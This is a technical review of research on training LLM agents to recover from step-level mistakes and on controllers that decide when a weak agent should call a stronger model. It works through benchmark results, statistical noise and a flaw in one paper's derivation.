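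STeCa calls this stage reinforced training and uses a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning. In effect, this is weighted imitation, because the examples are fixed in advance and no weight is negative.

The weights also matter much less on ALFWorld than on VirtualHome. In the knife example, the expert's remaining steps are to go to the sink, wash the knife, go to the countertop and put the knife down, while the agent does only the last two. Suppose identical actions are a distance of 0 apart and different ones a distance of 1. The best alignment then has a total distance of 2, and the normalised distance is 2/√(4² + 2²) ≈ 0.45. The repaired trajectory would have a weight of 1.45 on VirtualHome, where η = 1, and 1.0045 on ALFWorld, where η = 0.01. The normalised distance lies between 0 and 1, so every ALFWorld weight is between 0.99 and 1.01.

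### How often noise triggers a repair

Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 0.6 both before and after a harmless step. Five rollouts on each side give two counts of successes, K and K′, which tie with a probability of about 0.25. By symmetry, the later count is the lower one in half of the remaining cases:

P(flag) = ½ [ 1 − Σ_k P(K = k)² ] = ½ (1 − 0.252) ≈ 0.37

So the rule would flag this harmless step about 37% of the time. If a mistake cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4, the rule would catch it about 63% of the time.

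Wang and colleagues reason that a good action raises the chance of success, so a harmless step should have some margin before it is flagged. When they checked this on expert trajectories, the average score rose steadily towards the end of the task in both environments. The margin helps if the rise is large. A step that raises the true chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7 has a 25% risk of being wrongly flagged, and one that raises it to 0.8 has a 14% risk.

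Most steps can't raise the score that much, however, because over a whole attempt it can climb only from the agent's initial chance of success to 1. If the score starts at 0.6 and the task takes eight steps (the average for ALFWorld's expert trajectories), the climb to 1 averages 0.05 per step. A step that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.65 still has a 31% risk of being falsely flagged.

The rise is also uneven. A step score assumes that the agent will continue as usual, so completing a step the agent always gets right doesn't change the score. The score rises only when a step the agent could have got wrong is done right. Expert scores climb because the expert completes steps that the agent often fails, but they rise little or not at all at the easy steps in between. At those easy steps, the false-flag rate is 37% when the score is 0.6, 27% at 0.9 and 18% at 0.95.

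These risks add up over an attempt. For example, in an eight-step task, the agent might always pick an action that differs from the expert's but is equally good. Its true chance of success might climb evenly from 0.65 after the first action to 1 after the last. If every comparison uses fresh rollouts, the rule would then flag at least one of the seven later actions about 82% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the base agent has already trained on these tasks and may start well above 0.6.

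More rollouts would help, but only gradually. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how the chance of success changed during failed attempts at software repairs. They ran at least 8 continuations from each measured point and aimed for 32 on either side of the largest drop. Even so, they warn that raw differences between noisy estimates produce spurious drops, so they fit a curve that never rises and then look for the decisive step. To find where a decline begins, they use Fisher's exact test at the 5% level to check whether two success rates differ by more than chance would explain. With STeCa's five rollouts on each side, only a drop of four or five successes would pass that test.

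*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter rule before STeCa. Its method, IPR, also scores actions with five rollouts, but compares the agent's action with the expert's action at the same step. On ALFWorld, the rule requires the agent's score to be lower by more than 0.5 and the agent's attempt to end with a worse result than the expert's. If both actions lead to success 60% of the time, this gap in scores occurs by chance only about 5% of the time. Also requiring a worse final result lowers that to about 2%.

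IPR's scores were reasonably accurate on WebShop, where a hand-written formula can grade each page the agent reaches. The rollouts ranked two actions in the same order as the formula in up to 82% of pairs, and using more than five rollouts made little difference. But those pairs included only actions whose scores differed by at least 0.35. STeCa's rule has no minimum gap, so its accuracy is probably lower.

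When STeCa wrongly flags a harmless action as a mistake, the damage is limited. In the resulting training example, the agent writes that the action was a mistake and then follows the expert, so it still learns good actions. The likely harm is that the agent will learn to abandon reasonable plans. In ALFWorld that usually wastes a step or two, but it could matter more where actions are expensive or hard to undo.

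### Results on household tasks

The main experiment used 494 test tasks from VirtualHome and 274 from ALFWorld. Each benchmark had a "seen" set close to the training data and an "unseen" set with new variations. The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last five rows are versions of STeCa, each with one part changed.

| Method | VirtualHome seen | VirtualHome unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | Average |
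|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert trajectories | 64.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| E2CL | 67.1 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 68.2 |
| IPR | 67.6 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| STeCa | 69.6 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 70.9 |
| STeCa, fine-tuning plus preference training | 66.8 | 63.5 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| STeCa, plain fine-tuning | 68.8 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 69.6 |
| STeCa, scores from GPT-4o | 69.1 | 62.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 70.2 |
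| STeCa, scores from a reward model | 68.2 | 61.8 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| STeCa, agent writes its own reflections | 66.0 | 61.1 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 68.0 |

The published average for plain fine-tuning is 63.3, but the four scores beside it average 62.5. Either way, STeCa's lead over the agent it started from is large. GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on the tasks, averaged 31.2.

STeCa's lead over IPR is much smaller. IPR trains the agent to prefer the expert's continuation to its own failed one, using the same kind of pairwise loss that Zhai and colleagues used for their scorer. It repeats the cycle of exploration and training up to four times. This teaches the agent to avoid mistakes but gives it no examples of recovering from them. E2CL, an earlier method from the STeCa group, does fine-tune an agent on examples of corrected errors, along with plans and feedback from the environment.

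STeCa's 2.3-point lead over IPR is about one standard error of the difference if the two methods' results on the 768 test tasks count as independent samples. Both methods faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could give a smaller error. On the seen ALFWorld tasks, the four-point lead is five or six tasks out of 140. But STeCa led on all four test sets, and it also led on ALFWorld with two other base models. With Mistral-7B, it reached 73.3% on seen tasks and 75.3% on unseen tasks, compared with 71.4% and 73.9% for IPR. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 74.9% and 77.0%, compared with 72.3% and 75.8% for IPR.

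A larger worry is that Wang and colleagues presumably copied some of their comparison figures from a paper that Xiong and colleagues had published the year before. For Llama-2-7B, the ALFWorld scores for IPR and the other trained baselines that both papers include are identical to the last decimal. The two groups used different batch sizes and learning rates, and such differences can easily move a small model's success rate by a point or two. On the other hand, IPR's figures come from the best of its training rounds, which favours IPR.

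### What the ablations isolate

Replacing the weighted training with plain fine-tuning on the constructed data lowered the average from 70.9 to 69.6, still a point above IPR, so most of STeCa's gain comes from the data. On ALFWorld, the weights can hardly explain even the small remaining difference, since they are always within 1% of equal weighting. That difference is three tasks out of 140 on the seen set and fewer than two out of 134 on the unseen set, so it could easily be due to chance.

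The source of the scores made little difference either. The agent averaged 70.9 with scores from rollouts, 70.2 with scores directly from GPT-4o, and 69.3 with scores from a reward model trained on the rollout scores. Both alternatives still relied on rollouts, since GPT-4o's prompt included several actions that rollouts had already scored. Xiong and colleagues found a larger gap on WebShop, where IPR reached 71.3 with rollouts and 68.9 with a reward model, compared with 67.4 for a method that used no step scores.

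STeCa's results are more likely to come from training that tolerates a good deal of error in the flags, because the expert's actions follow whichever step the rule picks, than from GPT-4o finding mistakes almost as well as rollouts do. Language models and rollouts often disagree about where an attempt went wrong. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, among them GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in 47 failed attempts by a coding agent. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall, though with 16 continuations before and after each marked step, they would have missed some small drops. The comparison with STeCa is also imperfect, because software repair is harder to judge than household chores, and scoring a step is a different task from picking out the first mistake.

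The quality of the reflections mattered more. When the base agent wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the average fell to 68.0, slightly below IPR. STeCa's advantage over IPR therefore depends on reflections from a much stronger model. The base agent was given the expert's action and only had to explain why it was better, but fine-tuning on flawless trajectories had not taught it how.

In a contrasting case from mathematics, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026, *InT*) had a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compare its failed solutions with a reference solution, find the first error and write a single replacement step. On 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 tries, it succeeded 0.07% of the time when it continued from its original wrong step. Restarting from just before the error made no difference, but continuing from the replacement step raised success to 1.56%. With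 replacements written without the reference solution, success reached only 0.17%. A small model can therefore write useful corrections of its own work, at least if it is capable and has a reference solution to compare against.

In that experiment, Yang and colleagues also separated the benefit of the correction from the benefit of a fresh try. STeCa lacks this comparison because none of its variants removes only the repaired trajectories. The agent also trains on expert continuations from the same kinds of failure, so some or all of its gain could come from extra practice at the hard steps. The drop in performance with self-written reflections suggests that the repaired trajectories do have an effect, but it may only show that bad reflections are harmful.

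### Starting from a history that contains a mistake

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues put each agent in the situation STeCa trains for. They took histories that ended in a flagged action, restored the environment to that point and let the agent continue. STeCa did better than the other methods, and its success rate on unseen VirtualHome tasks was 14.8% higher than IPR's in relative terms. When the researchers removed the flagged action from each history and ran the agents again, STeCa's success rate hardly changed, while the other methods did clearly better.

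This is the best evidence that the training teaches recovery. It also suggests that many of the flagged actions were real mistakes, since they affected the other agents. But each set had only 100 histories, and the "seen" ones came from STeCa's training data. The agent had already practised the correct continuation of those histories, so only the unseen results are useful for judging recovery in general.

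Every test history also consists of an expert's path followed by one wrong action, after which the agent takes over. The repaired trajectories in training have the same pattern, so the agent practises revising a mistake in the step right after it. But many mistakes become apparent only later. In the original knife run, nothing looked wrong until the agent had put the knife down and the task did not end. It is an open question whether STeCa's agent would then connect this to the missing wash, and whether it could handle a history with several mistakes, which is typical of long attempts by weak agents.

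The paper also doesn't report how often the agent reflected on a mistake during ordinary attempts, how often it was right to, or how often it abandoned an action that would have worked, so the recovery and disruption rates are unknown. A higher success rate could come from better revisions or from fewer mistakes in the first place, and Kumar and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on corrections tended towards making fewer mistakes. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants more tasks completed, but it matters a lot for a controller, which has to decide when a revision is worthwhile.

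### Other sources of repairs

Related methods differ mainly in who finds the mistake and where the right continuation comes from.

| Method | What finds the mistake | Source of the right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| STeCa | Falling rollout scores | The expert's trajectory, with a reflection by GPT-4o |
| STeP | A larger model watching each step | That model's correction, then the agent's own steps |
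| Agent-R | The agent, reviewing a failed attempt | A successful neighbouring branch of a search tree |
| Agent-Reflex | An analyser model and an automatic check | The agent's own retry with a hint |
| ProCeedRL | A critic scoring each step | A rewritten action, then the agent's own steps |

STeP, the method in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of expert steps that may not fit. It first trains Llama-2-7B-Chat on half of the expert trajectories for ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science experiments. On the remaining tasks, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, a much larger open model, judges each of the agent's actions as it happens. When Qwen finds an error, it writes a first-person reflection and a corrected action, which the environment carries out. The agent continues from the state its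 mistake produced, and STeP keeps the trajectory only if the task succeeds.

The wrong steps stay in these trajectories, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach the agent to repeat them. STeP therefore masks them in the loss:

L = −E[ Σ_i δ_i log π(a_i | history) ], with δ_i = 0 for a wrong step and 1 otherwise

The agent can see the mistake in its history but isn't trained to make it. STeCa achieves the same effect in a different way, by applying the loss only to what comes after the wrong action. Chen and colleagues obtained 708 repaired trajectories and combined them with the first half of the expert data. The resulting agent did better on all three benchmarks than one trained on every expert trajectory, although it had about 37% fewer examples. This suggests that a repaired trajectory can be more useful for training than an additional flawless one. It doesn't rule out that the main benefit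 came from the larger model's help, because the experts' reasoning had come from GPT-4 and the repairs came from another strong model.

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs no stronger model to find or correct the error. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to collect successful and failed attempts that share their first steps. The agent then reviews a failed attempt and labels its actions good, bad or uncertain (*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). The method joins the failed attempt, at the first error the agent can recognise, to a successful branch that starts from the same point in the tree. The agent repeats the process as it improves and can find errors it previously missed. Agent-R beat its baselines by 5.59% across three interactive environments. Getting repairs depends on luck in the search, because a task the agent never completes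 has no successful branch to join.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid that limit by giving the agent hints. They compare successes and failures from nine models to extract 1,170 short recovery rules for 557 simulated tool environments. For one part of the training data, they reset the environment to just before the agent's first error, add the relevant rule to its prompt and let it try again. If an automatic check confirms success, they delete the rule and keep the agent's new steps. The agent learns from its own words, which should be easier for it to imitate than an expert's. Since these retries begin before the error, they show the agent how to avoid a mistake more than how to recover from one. In another part of the data, they cover recovery by inserting a simulated user's correction after the error. Qwen3-8B trained with the full method averaged 58.6 on five tool-use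 benchmarks, but that method also includes reinforcement learning with deliberately unreliable tools, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs.

ProCeedRL replaces any step that its critic scores low with a rewritten action, so the mistake no longer appears in the record. On ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues used the agent itself as the critic. After training, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 51.4% of tasks in familiar settings and 55.2% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.2% and 53.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, ProCeedRL scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in familiar settings and 0.8 points lower in unfamiliar ones. A very small agent may be too poor a critic of its own work for the method to help.

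RePro repairs nothing. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, have the agent estimate at each step what percentage of the task it has completed, then revise all of those estimates once it knows how the attempt ended. If p_t is the revised estimate at step t, the agent earns an extra reward of

β (p_{t+1} − p_t)

for each step before the last. It earns a further reward when its original estimates agree with the revised ones. The idea came from a trial on WebShop in which simply asking for progress estimates did harm. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 42.8% to 36.3% when it had to assess its progress before each action, and rose to 47.3% when it first saw examples of assessments made with hindsight.

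After training, a 3-billion-parameter agent's estimates were on average 32 percentage points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, compared with about 1 point without RePro. But the agent made these revised estimates after learning the result, so they don't show that it could tell during an attempt that it was failing. A controller would need estimates made during the attempt.

ALFWorld scores have risen a lot since STeCa, whose best result was 77.0%. With RePro, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent averaged 96.0% late in training, compared with 78.5% for one trained by reinforcement learning that was asked for the same progress estimates but not rewarded for them. A 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 97.5% with RePro and 97.8% with a simpler version that only penalised badly formatted estimates. Both agents are smaller than the model behind STeCa's best result. Small agents can now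 solve nearly all of ALFWorld without training on repaired trajectories, so a convincing test of repairs would need harder tasks and a strong reinforcement-learning baseline.

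## A separate helper with a limited number of interventions

An agent trained on repaired mistakes decides for itself when to revise, and an operator can't easily adjust that decision. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate helper model that reads the state of the task before each action and decides whether the agent should act alone or get help. When the helper requests help, a stronger model or a short search picks that one action, then the agent resumes. The operator sets roughly how many requests to allow per task, and the helper learns through training where they are most useful.

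A simpler controller, tried before the helper was built, called for help whenever a process reward model (PRM) gave a low score. The scores predicted failure fairly well but were a poor guide to when to help.

### Why a threshold picks poor moments

The experiments use Situated Instruction Following, a benchmark of simulated household tasks with vague instructions. The agent reads text descriptions and picks commands such as "Go to Room X" and "Explore Room X". In the easier tasks it moves an object from one place to another. In the harder ones a person gives an ambiguous hint about where the object is, and someone may have moved it. There are 40 test tasks of each type. The agents are GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

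Min and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on whether the agent's attempts from each state succeeded. They predicted that an attempt would fail if its lowest PRM score before the final step fell below a threshold. For GPT-4o-mini on the harder tasks, these predictions were right 90% of the time. But always predicting failure would have been right about 77% of the time, because the agent failed that share of the tasks. The prediction also required nearly the whole attempt, so it came too late to be of much use.

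They then used the scores during the attempt, calling for help on one action whenever the score fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds to catch the hardest 10% or 30% of states on a separate set of tasks, and compared this method with calling for help at random. The table gives percentage success rates on the harder tasks, with the average number of calls per task in brackets.

| Agent | Source of help | Random, 10% | PRM, 10% | Random, 30% | PRM, 30% |
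|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 48 (1.2) | 30 (0.9) | 65 (4.0) | 45 (2.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Search | 25 (1.0) | 23 (1.2) | 33 (3.9) | 50 (2.5) |
| Llama 3B | Better Llama 3B | 48 (1.1) | 43 (1.0) | 50 (2.9) | 43 (1.8) |
| Llama 3B | Search | 43 (1.4) | 40 (1.1) | 48 (3.7) | 38 (2.5) |

Random timing did better than the PRM's timing in seven of the eight comparisons. Part of the gap comes from the PRM making fewer calls, and with 40 tasks any single comparison is weak evidence. Still, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 2.5 calls at moments the PRM chose (45%) than with 1.2 calls at random moments (48%).

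Min and colleagues attribute this to toggling. A helped action raises the score above the threshold, so control returns to the agent. The agent goes back to what it was doing, and the score falls below the threshold, which triggers another call. For example, a stronger model might send the agent towards the kitchen, and the agent might turn straight back to the bedroom it was searching, wasting the call. In the attempt that Min and colleagues plot, this cycle kept the agent in states with a low chance of success, while an attempt with random help finished the task at step 10.

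Handing over the rest of the task would stop the toggling, but it uses up calls quickly. When GPT-4o took over a random 30% of tasks from GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 38% with 2.8 calls per task. Using single calls at random steps raised the success rate to 48% with 1.2 calls per task.

The PRM seems much better than random choice at selecting whole tasks to hand over, but the paper's main comparison exaggerates this advantage. With a perfect helper, GPT-4o-mini reached 75% when the PRM chose the tasks, against a printed 38% when 30% of tasks were chosen at random. Perfect help on a random 30% should give about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.23 = 46%. The printed 38% matches the figure for help from GPT-4o, so it is probably a copying error. The PRM rule also handed over more work, using 5.3 calls per task against 2.8 for random choice when GPT-4o was the helper. It also let the agent finish the task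 before deciding whether to start again with help. A version that decided after five steps had mixed results.

### Putting a price on each call

A score threshold does not account for how much the outcome would improve with help or what the agent will do after it regains control. Min and colleagues estimate both from recorded attempts, then solve for the best policy.

The method starts by recording transitions between states. The agent attempts 1,000 training tasks several times, with help triggered at random at rates from 0 to 100%. For each step, a table records the state s, whether the agent had help, and the next state s′. If help in some state led to the kitchen three times out of four, the estimate of P_help(kitchen | s) is 0.75. Because help is random, the table covers both options in the metareasoning rule, intervening and waiting. This approach needs states that occur repeatedly,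 which is realistic with a few rooms and commands but much less so on the open web.

The next phase is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task to find the best choice in every state. A successful attempt earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and each call costs a price r. The price needn't match any real expense. It acts as a dial, with a higher price producing fewer calls. If γ is a discount on later rewards, the value of a state is

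V(s) = max{ γ Σ P_nohelp(s′|s) V(s′), −r + γ Σ P_help(s′|s) V(s′) }

This value splits into two parts:

V(s) = S(s) − r M(s)

Here S is the expected success and M is the expected number of calls from this state onwards, both discounted. For the two choices in state s,

S_help = γ Σ P_help(s′|s) S(s′) and M_help = 1 + γ Σ P_help(s′|s) M(s′)

S_nohelp = γ Σ P_nohelp(s′|s) S(s′) and M_nohelp = γ Σ P_nohelp(s′|s) M(s′)

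Help is the better choice when S_help − r M_help is greater than S_nohelp − r M_nohelp, which rearranges to

S_help − S_nohelp > r (M_help − M_nohelp)

The helper should therefore call when the gain in success exceeds r times the added usage. Added usage includes later calls, so if a call will soon need two more to support it, the gain has to justify all three. The value of not calling likewise includes any help the agent will get later.

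Suppose an agent has to fetch a toy in two steps, with no discounting. It first picks a room, choosing the right one 50% of the time alone and 90% of the time with help. It then searches the room. In the right room, it finds the toy 80% of the time alone and 90% with help. In the wrong room, it still completes the task 10% of the time alone and 50% with help.

Let the price be 0.15. In the right room, help adds 0.10 to the chance of success, which is less than the price, so the agent searches alone (S = 0.8, M = 0). In the wrong room, help adds 0.40, so the helper calls (S = 0.5, M = 1). The first step then works out as follows:

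- Without help, S = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and M = 0.5.
- With help, S = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 and M = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The gain is 0.12 and the added usage is 0.6 calls, which cost 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. The helper should call. Other prices give different policies:

| Price r | When the helper calls | Expected calls | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | At both steps | 2.0 | 86% |
| 0.15 | At the first step, then only in the wrong room | 1.1 | 77% |
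| 0.25 | Only in the wrong room | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.50 | Never | 0 | 45% |

To meet a budget of helper calls, the procedure sets a penalty for each call, computes the expected number of calls from the starting state, and adjusts the penalty until that number fits the budget. Solving for each penalty takes minutes, needs no graphics processor, and reuses the same recordings. The budget limits the average number of calls, so a single attempt can exceed it.

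The table has no entries for states outside the recordings, so in the last phase Min and colleagues fine-tune a language model to imitate the solved policy. The fine-tuned model takes a state as input and outputs "help" or "no help", and it serves as the helper on new tasks.

### A mistake in the printed rule

The paper gives a different definition of added usage, which weights each count by a success probability:

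ΔM = p_help M_help − p_nohelp M_nohelp

The helper calls when r < Δp/ΔM, where Δp = p_help − p_nohelp. The paper weights the two usage counts in ΔM, but the weights don't follow from the value equation. Calls count whether the attempt succeeds or fails, so ΔM should be M_help − M_nohelp. The paper's appendix derives the usage counts correctly but introduces the weights without deriving them.

The weights understate the penalty for calls in states where the agent is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a call at the last step raises the chance of success from 0 to 2%. The correct rule makes this call only if the penalty per call is below 0.02. Under the printed rule, Δp = 0.02 and ΔM = 0.02 × 1 − 0 = 0.02, so the ratio is 1 and the call goes ahead at any penalty below 1. In the toy example with a penalty of 0.5, the printed rule triggers a call in the wrong room, because 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is above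 0.5. That choice is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while leaving the agent alone is worth 0.1.

Dividing by the added usage is also unsafe, even with the right definition, because the added usage can be negative. For example, one good call may make two later calls unnecessary. If that call also raises the chance of success, the ratio is negative and the printed test rejects the call, even though it improves both usage and success.

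The procedure also takes its success probabilities from PRMs trained once, although the derivation needs these probabilities to change with the policy. The proof that the procedure converges to the best policy relies on the procedure being equivalent to the value equation, so the proof fails for the printed version. The experimental results are still valid for the helpers that Min and colleagues trained, but those helpers are not guaranteed to be optimal, and a corrected rule might do better.

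### What the helper achieved

The main results are for the Llama agent on the harder tasks. The helper was another 3-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned on a perfect agent's trajectories.

| Policy | Success % | Calls per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30.0 | 0 | 12.3 |
| Help at every step | 67.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Random, 10% | 47.5 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Random, 30% | 50.0 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
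| PRM threshold, 10% | 42.5 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PRM threshold, 30% | 42.5 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Helper, high price | 47.5 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Helper, middle price | 62.5 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Helper, low price | 60.0 | 2.2 | 8.7 |

With one call per task, the helper came within two tasks of the result for help at every step. It improved on no help by 13 tasks out of 40, about three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. It is less certain that the learned timing beats random timing. The helper led random help by 15 points (six tasks) and the PRM threshold by 20 points (eight tasks), but each success rate has a standard error of about 8 points, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 11. The middle penalty per call was also the best of three tried on the same test tasks, which biases its result slightly upward.

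On the easier tasks, the helper reached 60.0% with 1.6 calls, while random help reached 50.0% with 1.5 calls. Help at every step also reached 60.0%, but used 4.6 calls.

Learned timing was barely better than random timing when the help was a search, which samples five candidate actions from the agent and uses a PRM to choose among them. With 1.4 searches per task, learned timing reached 45% and random timing 43%. With about twice as many, they reached 50% and 48%. Each lead is a single task. The strong result therefore comes from one kind of help, a model that could do these tasks. That model was the same size as the agent, so using it for every step would have taken no more compute than running the agent, and the experiment tests the timing of help without demonstrating an actual saving.

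The solved policy also underestimated how often the helper would call. It predicted 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 calls for the three prices, and the actual numbers were 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2. With search at the low price, it predicted 1.3 calls and the actual number was 3.2. Discounting explains some of the gap, because it counts a later call as less than one. An operator with a firm budget would need to measure usage on real attempts before relying on a price.

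The paper's account of its weakest setting conflicts with its tables. According to the text, results at a high r suffered because frequent help took the agent into unfamiliar states, where it produced invalid commands, and success on the training tasks was highest at that setting. In the tables, a high r gives the fewest calls and the lowest success on training tasks, at 46%, compared with 56% at the middle r and 60% at the low r. Both statements make sense if "high" and "low" are swapped in the text. On that reading, invalid commands caused about 75% of the failures at 2.2 calls per task, which would be 12 of the 40 tasks. If so, too much help can harm a small agent trained only on its own trajectories, because it doesn't know how to continue from the states the help leaves it in.

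Min and colleagues also tested how the helper handles states missing from the table. They divided the training tasks into those where the solved policy stayed within recorded states to the end and those where it reached an unrecorded one. At the middle penalty per call, the helper succeeded on 63% of the first group with 0.92 calls per task, and on 49% of the second with 0.78. The second group may contain harder tasks, so a clearer comparison is with a helper trained only on the states along the solved policy's path, which succeeded on 29% of the second group with 3.35 calls per task. A helper therefore needs training examples from many states the solved policy would never visit.

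### Rewriting single steps of a solution

Several later methods also learn where to use a limited amount of help, but most of their tests involve written reasoning, where there is no environment that a mistake could change. *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses mainly mathematics problems. A cheap model writes each step of the solution and a PRM scores it. The controller either keeps the step or has an expensive model rewrite it, and the cheap model then continues.

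A plain threshold works well here. The cheap model was Qwen2.5-3B and the expensive one Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the threshold closed 95% of the accuracy gap between them while using 25% of the tokens that Claude would have generated alone. The best method that assigned each whole problem to one model needed 54%. On AIME, a harder competition, the figures were 43% and 81%. (These counts leave out the cheap model and the PRM, which has 7 billion parameters.)

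This result probably differs from Min and colleagues' because the PRM scores are for different things. In TRIM, the PRM scores a proposed step, and a rewrite replaces that step before later steps build on it. In the household tasks, the PRM scores the state the agent is already in, and one good action may not be enough to recover from a bad state.

In TRIM, as in Min and colleagues' work, returning control immediately worked better than handing it over permanently. When Claude wrote everything after the first low score, closing 95% of the gap took 39% of its tokens on MATH-500 and 68% on AIME. At the lowest threshold tested on MATH-500, rewriting steps led to correct answers on 30 problems that the cheap model had failed alone, and 19 of those needed only one rewritten step.

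Kapoor and colleagues also trained a small neural network to make the decision. It receives the current step's score, the lowest earlier score, the step's length and its position. Reinforcement learning maximises

J = E[ R − λ × (tokens written by the expensive model) ]

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ plays the part of Min and colleagues' price r. This lowered the share of Claude's tokens to 17% on MATH-500 and 38% on AIME.

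A further version treats the scores as noisy evidence of whether the solution is correct so far, wrong only in the latest step, or wrong in an earlier step. A rewrite can rescue the solution if only the latest step is wrong, but in this model an earlier error is fatal. The controller can therefore stop requesting rewrites for solutions that are probably beyond rescue, which a threshold can't do. It needed 18% of Claude's tokens on MATH-500 and 28% on AIME. Agents would need a different model of errors, since the agents that Duan and colleagues studied resolved about half of their errors without help.

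Training a network helped most when the PRM's scores were bad. Kapoor and colleagues degraded the scores by feeding the PRM wrongly formatted input, and tested on OlympiadBench, another set of math problems. The threshold's share of expensive tokens rose from 47% to 83%. A network trained on the degraded scores needed 45%, close to the 43% needed by one trained on good scores, though the comparison is approximate because the two networks were trained on different problem sets. This result could matter for agents because their steps are harder to score than steps in math.

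The only test outside mathematics was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the threshold needed 62% of the larger model's tokens. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that directs a frozen reasoning model to continue, shorten its reasoning, skip ahead or stop. Its tests also covered only reasoning in mathematics, science and code.

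### Handing over as a stopping problem

A permanent handover is a simpler problem because the controller decides only once. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats it as an optimal-stopping problem, which involves choosing when to stop gathering evidence and act. A small model writes an answer over T steps. At each step the controller updates b, the estimated probability that the finished answer will be right, using signals such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. A larger model would be right with probability q.

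Let k be the cost of each further step by the small model, h the cost of a handover and L the cost of a wrong answer. If the only options are to hand over now or let the small model finish, handing over is cheaper when

h + (1 − q)L < (T − t)k + (1 − b)L

which gives the threshold

b < q − h/L + (T − t)k/L

This rule leaves out a third option, waiting for more evidence and handing over later. Shaikh shows the effect of this omission in a simulation with 40 steps, q = 0.9, h = 0.15, L = 1 and k = 0.002. The threshold at the first step is 0.75 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828. The small model starts with a 60% chance of being right, so the rule hands over 62% of the questions after a single step.

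Dynamic programming gives a policy that waits much longer. Its threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.08 during the answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the simple rule, and had a lower penalty. It waits this long because the penalty for waiting is almost zero and waiting does no harm here. For an agent about to buy the wrong product, the thresholds would have to be higher.

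The policy depends on b being well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance turn out right about 70% of the time. Shaikh proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, the average extra cost from using an estimate b̂ instead of the true b is at most

L × E|b̂ − b|

Confident mistakes reduce accuracy the most. When the simulation gave 30% of the failing answers the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Handovers also fell, from 47% of questions to 37%, even though the small model needed more of them.

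The test on real models was narrower, since it left out the dynamic programming policy and had no agent acting in an environment. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote short programs for 257 tasks, with the 7-billion-parameter version as backup. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the larger model took over on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the two together solved 74.7%. They generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, because the handovers cut off so many failing answers. But each token from the larger model takes more than four times as much computation, so the total computation was higher.

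These results also cast doubt on the formula's assumption that q is the same for every task. The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the small model failed. When an answer is almost certainly wrong, the formula would therefore overstate the benefit of a handover by about 25 percentage points.

### Choosing whether to use past experience

The intervention can also be information from earlier tasks. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMCE, a controller that decides before each task what to add to the prompt. It can add nothing, add records of similar tasks, add general guidance distilled from past tasks, or write new guidance and add that. It decides once per task, so it can't react to an error during the attempt.

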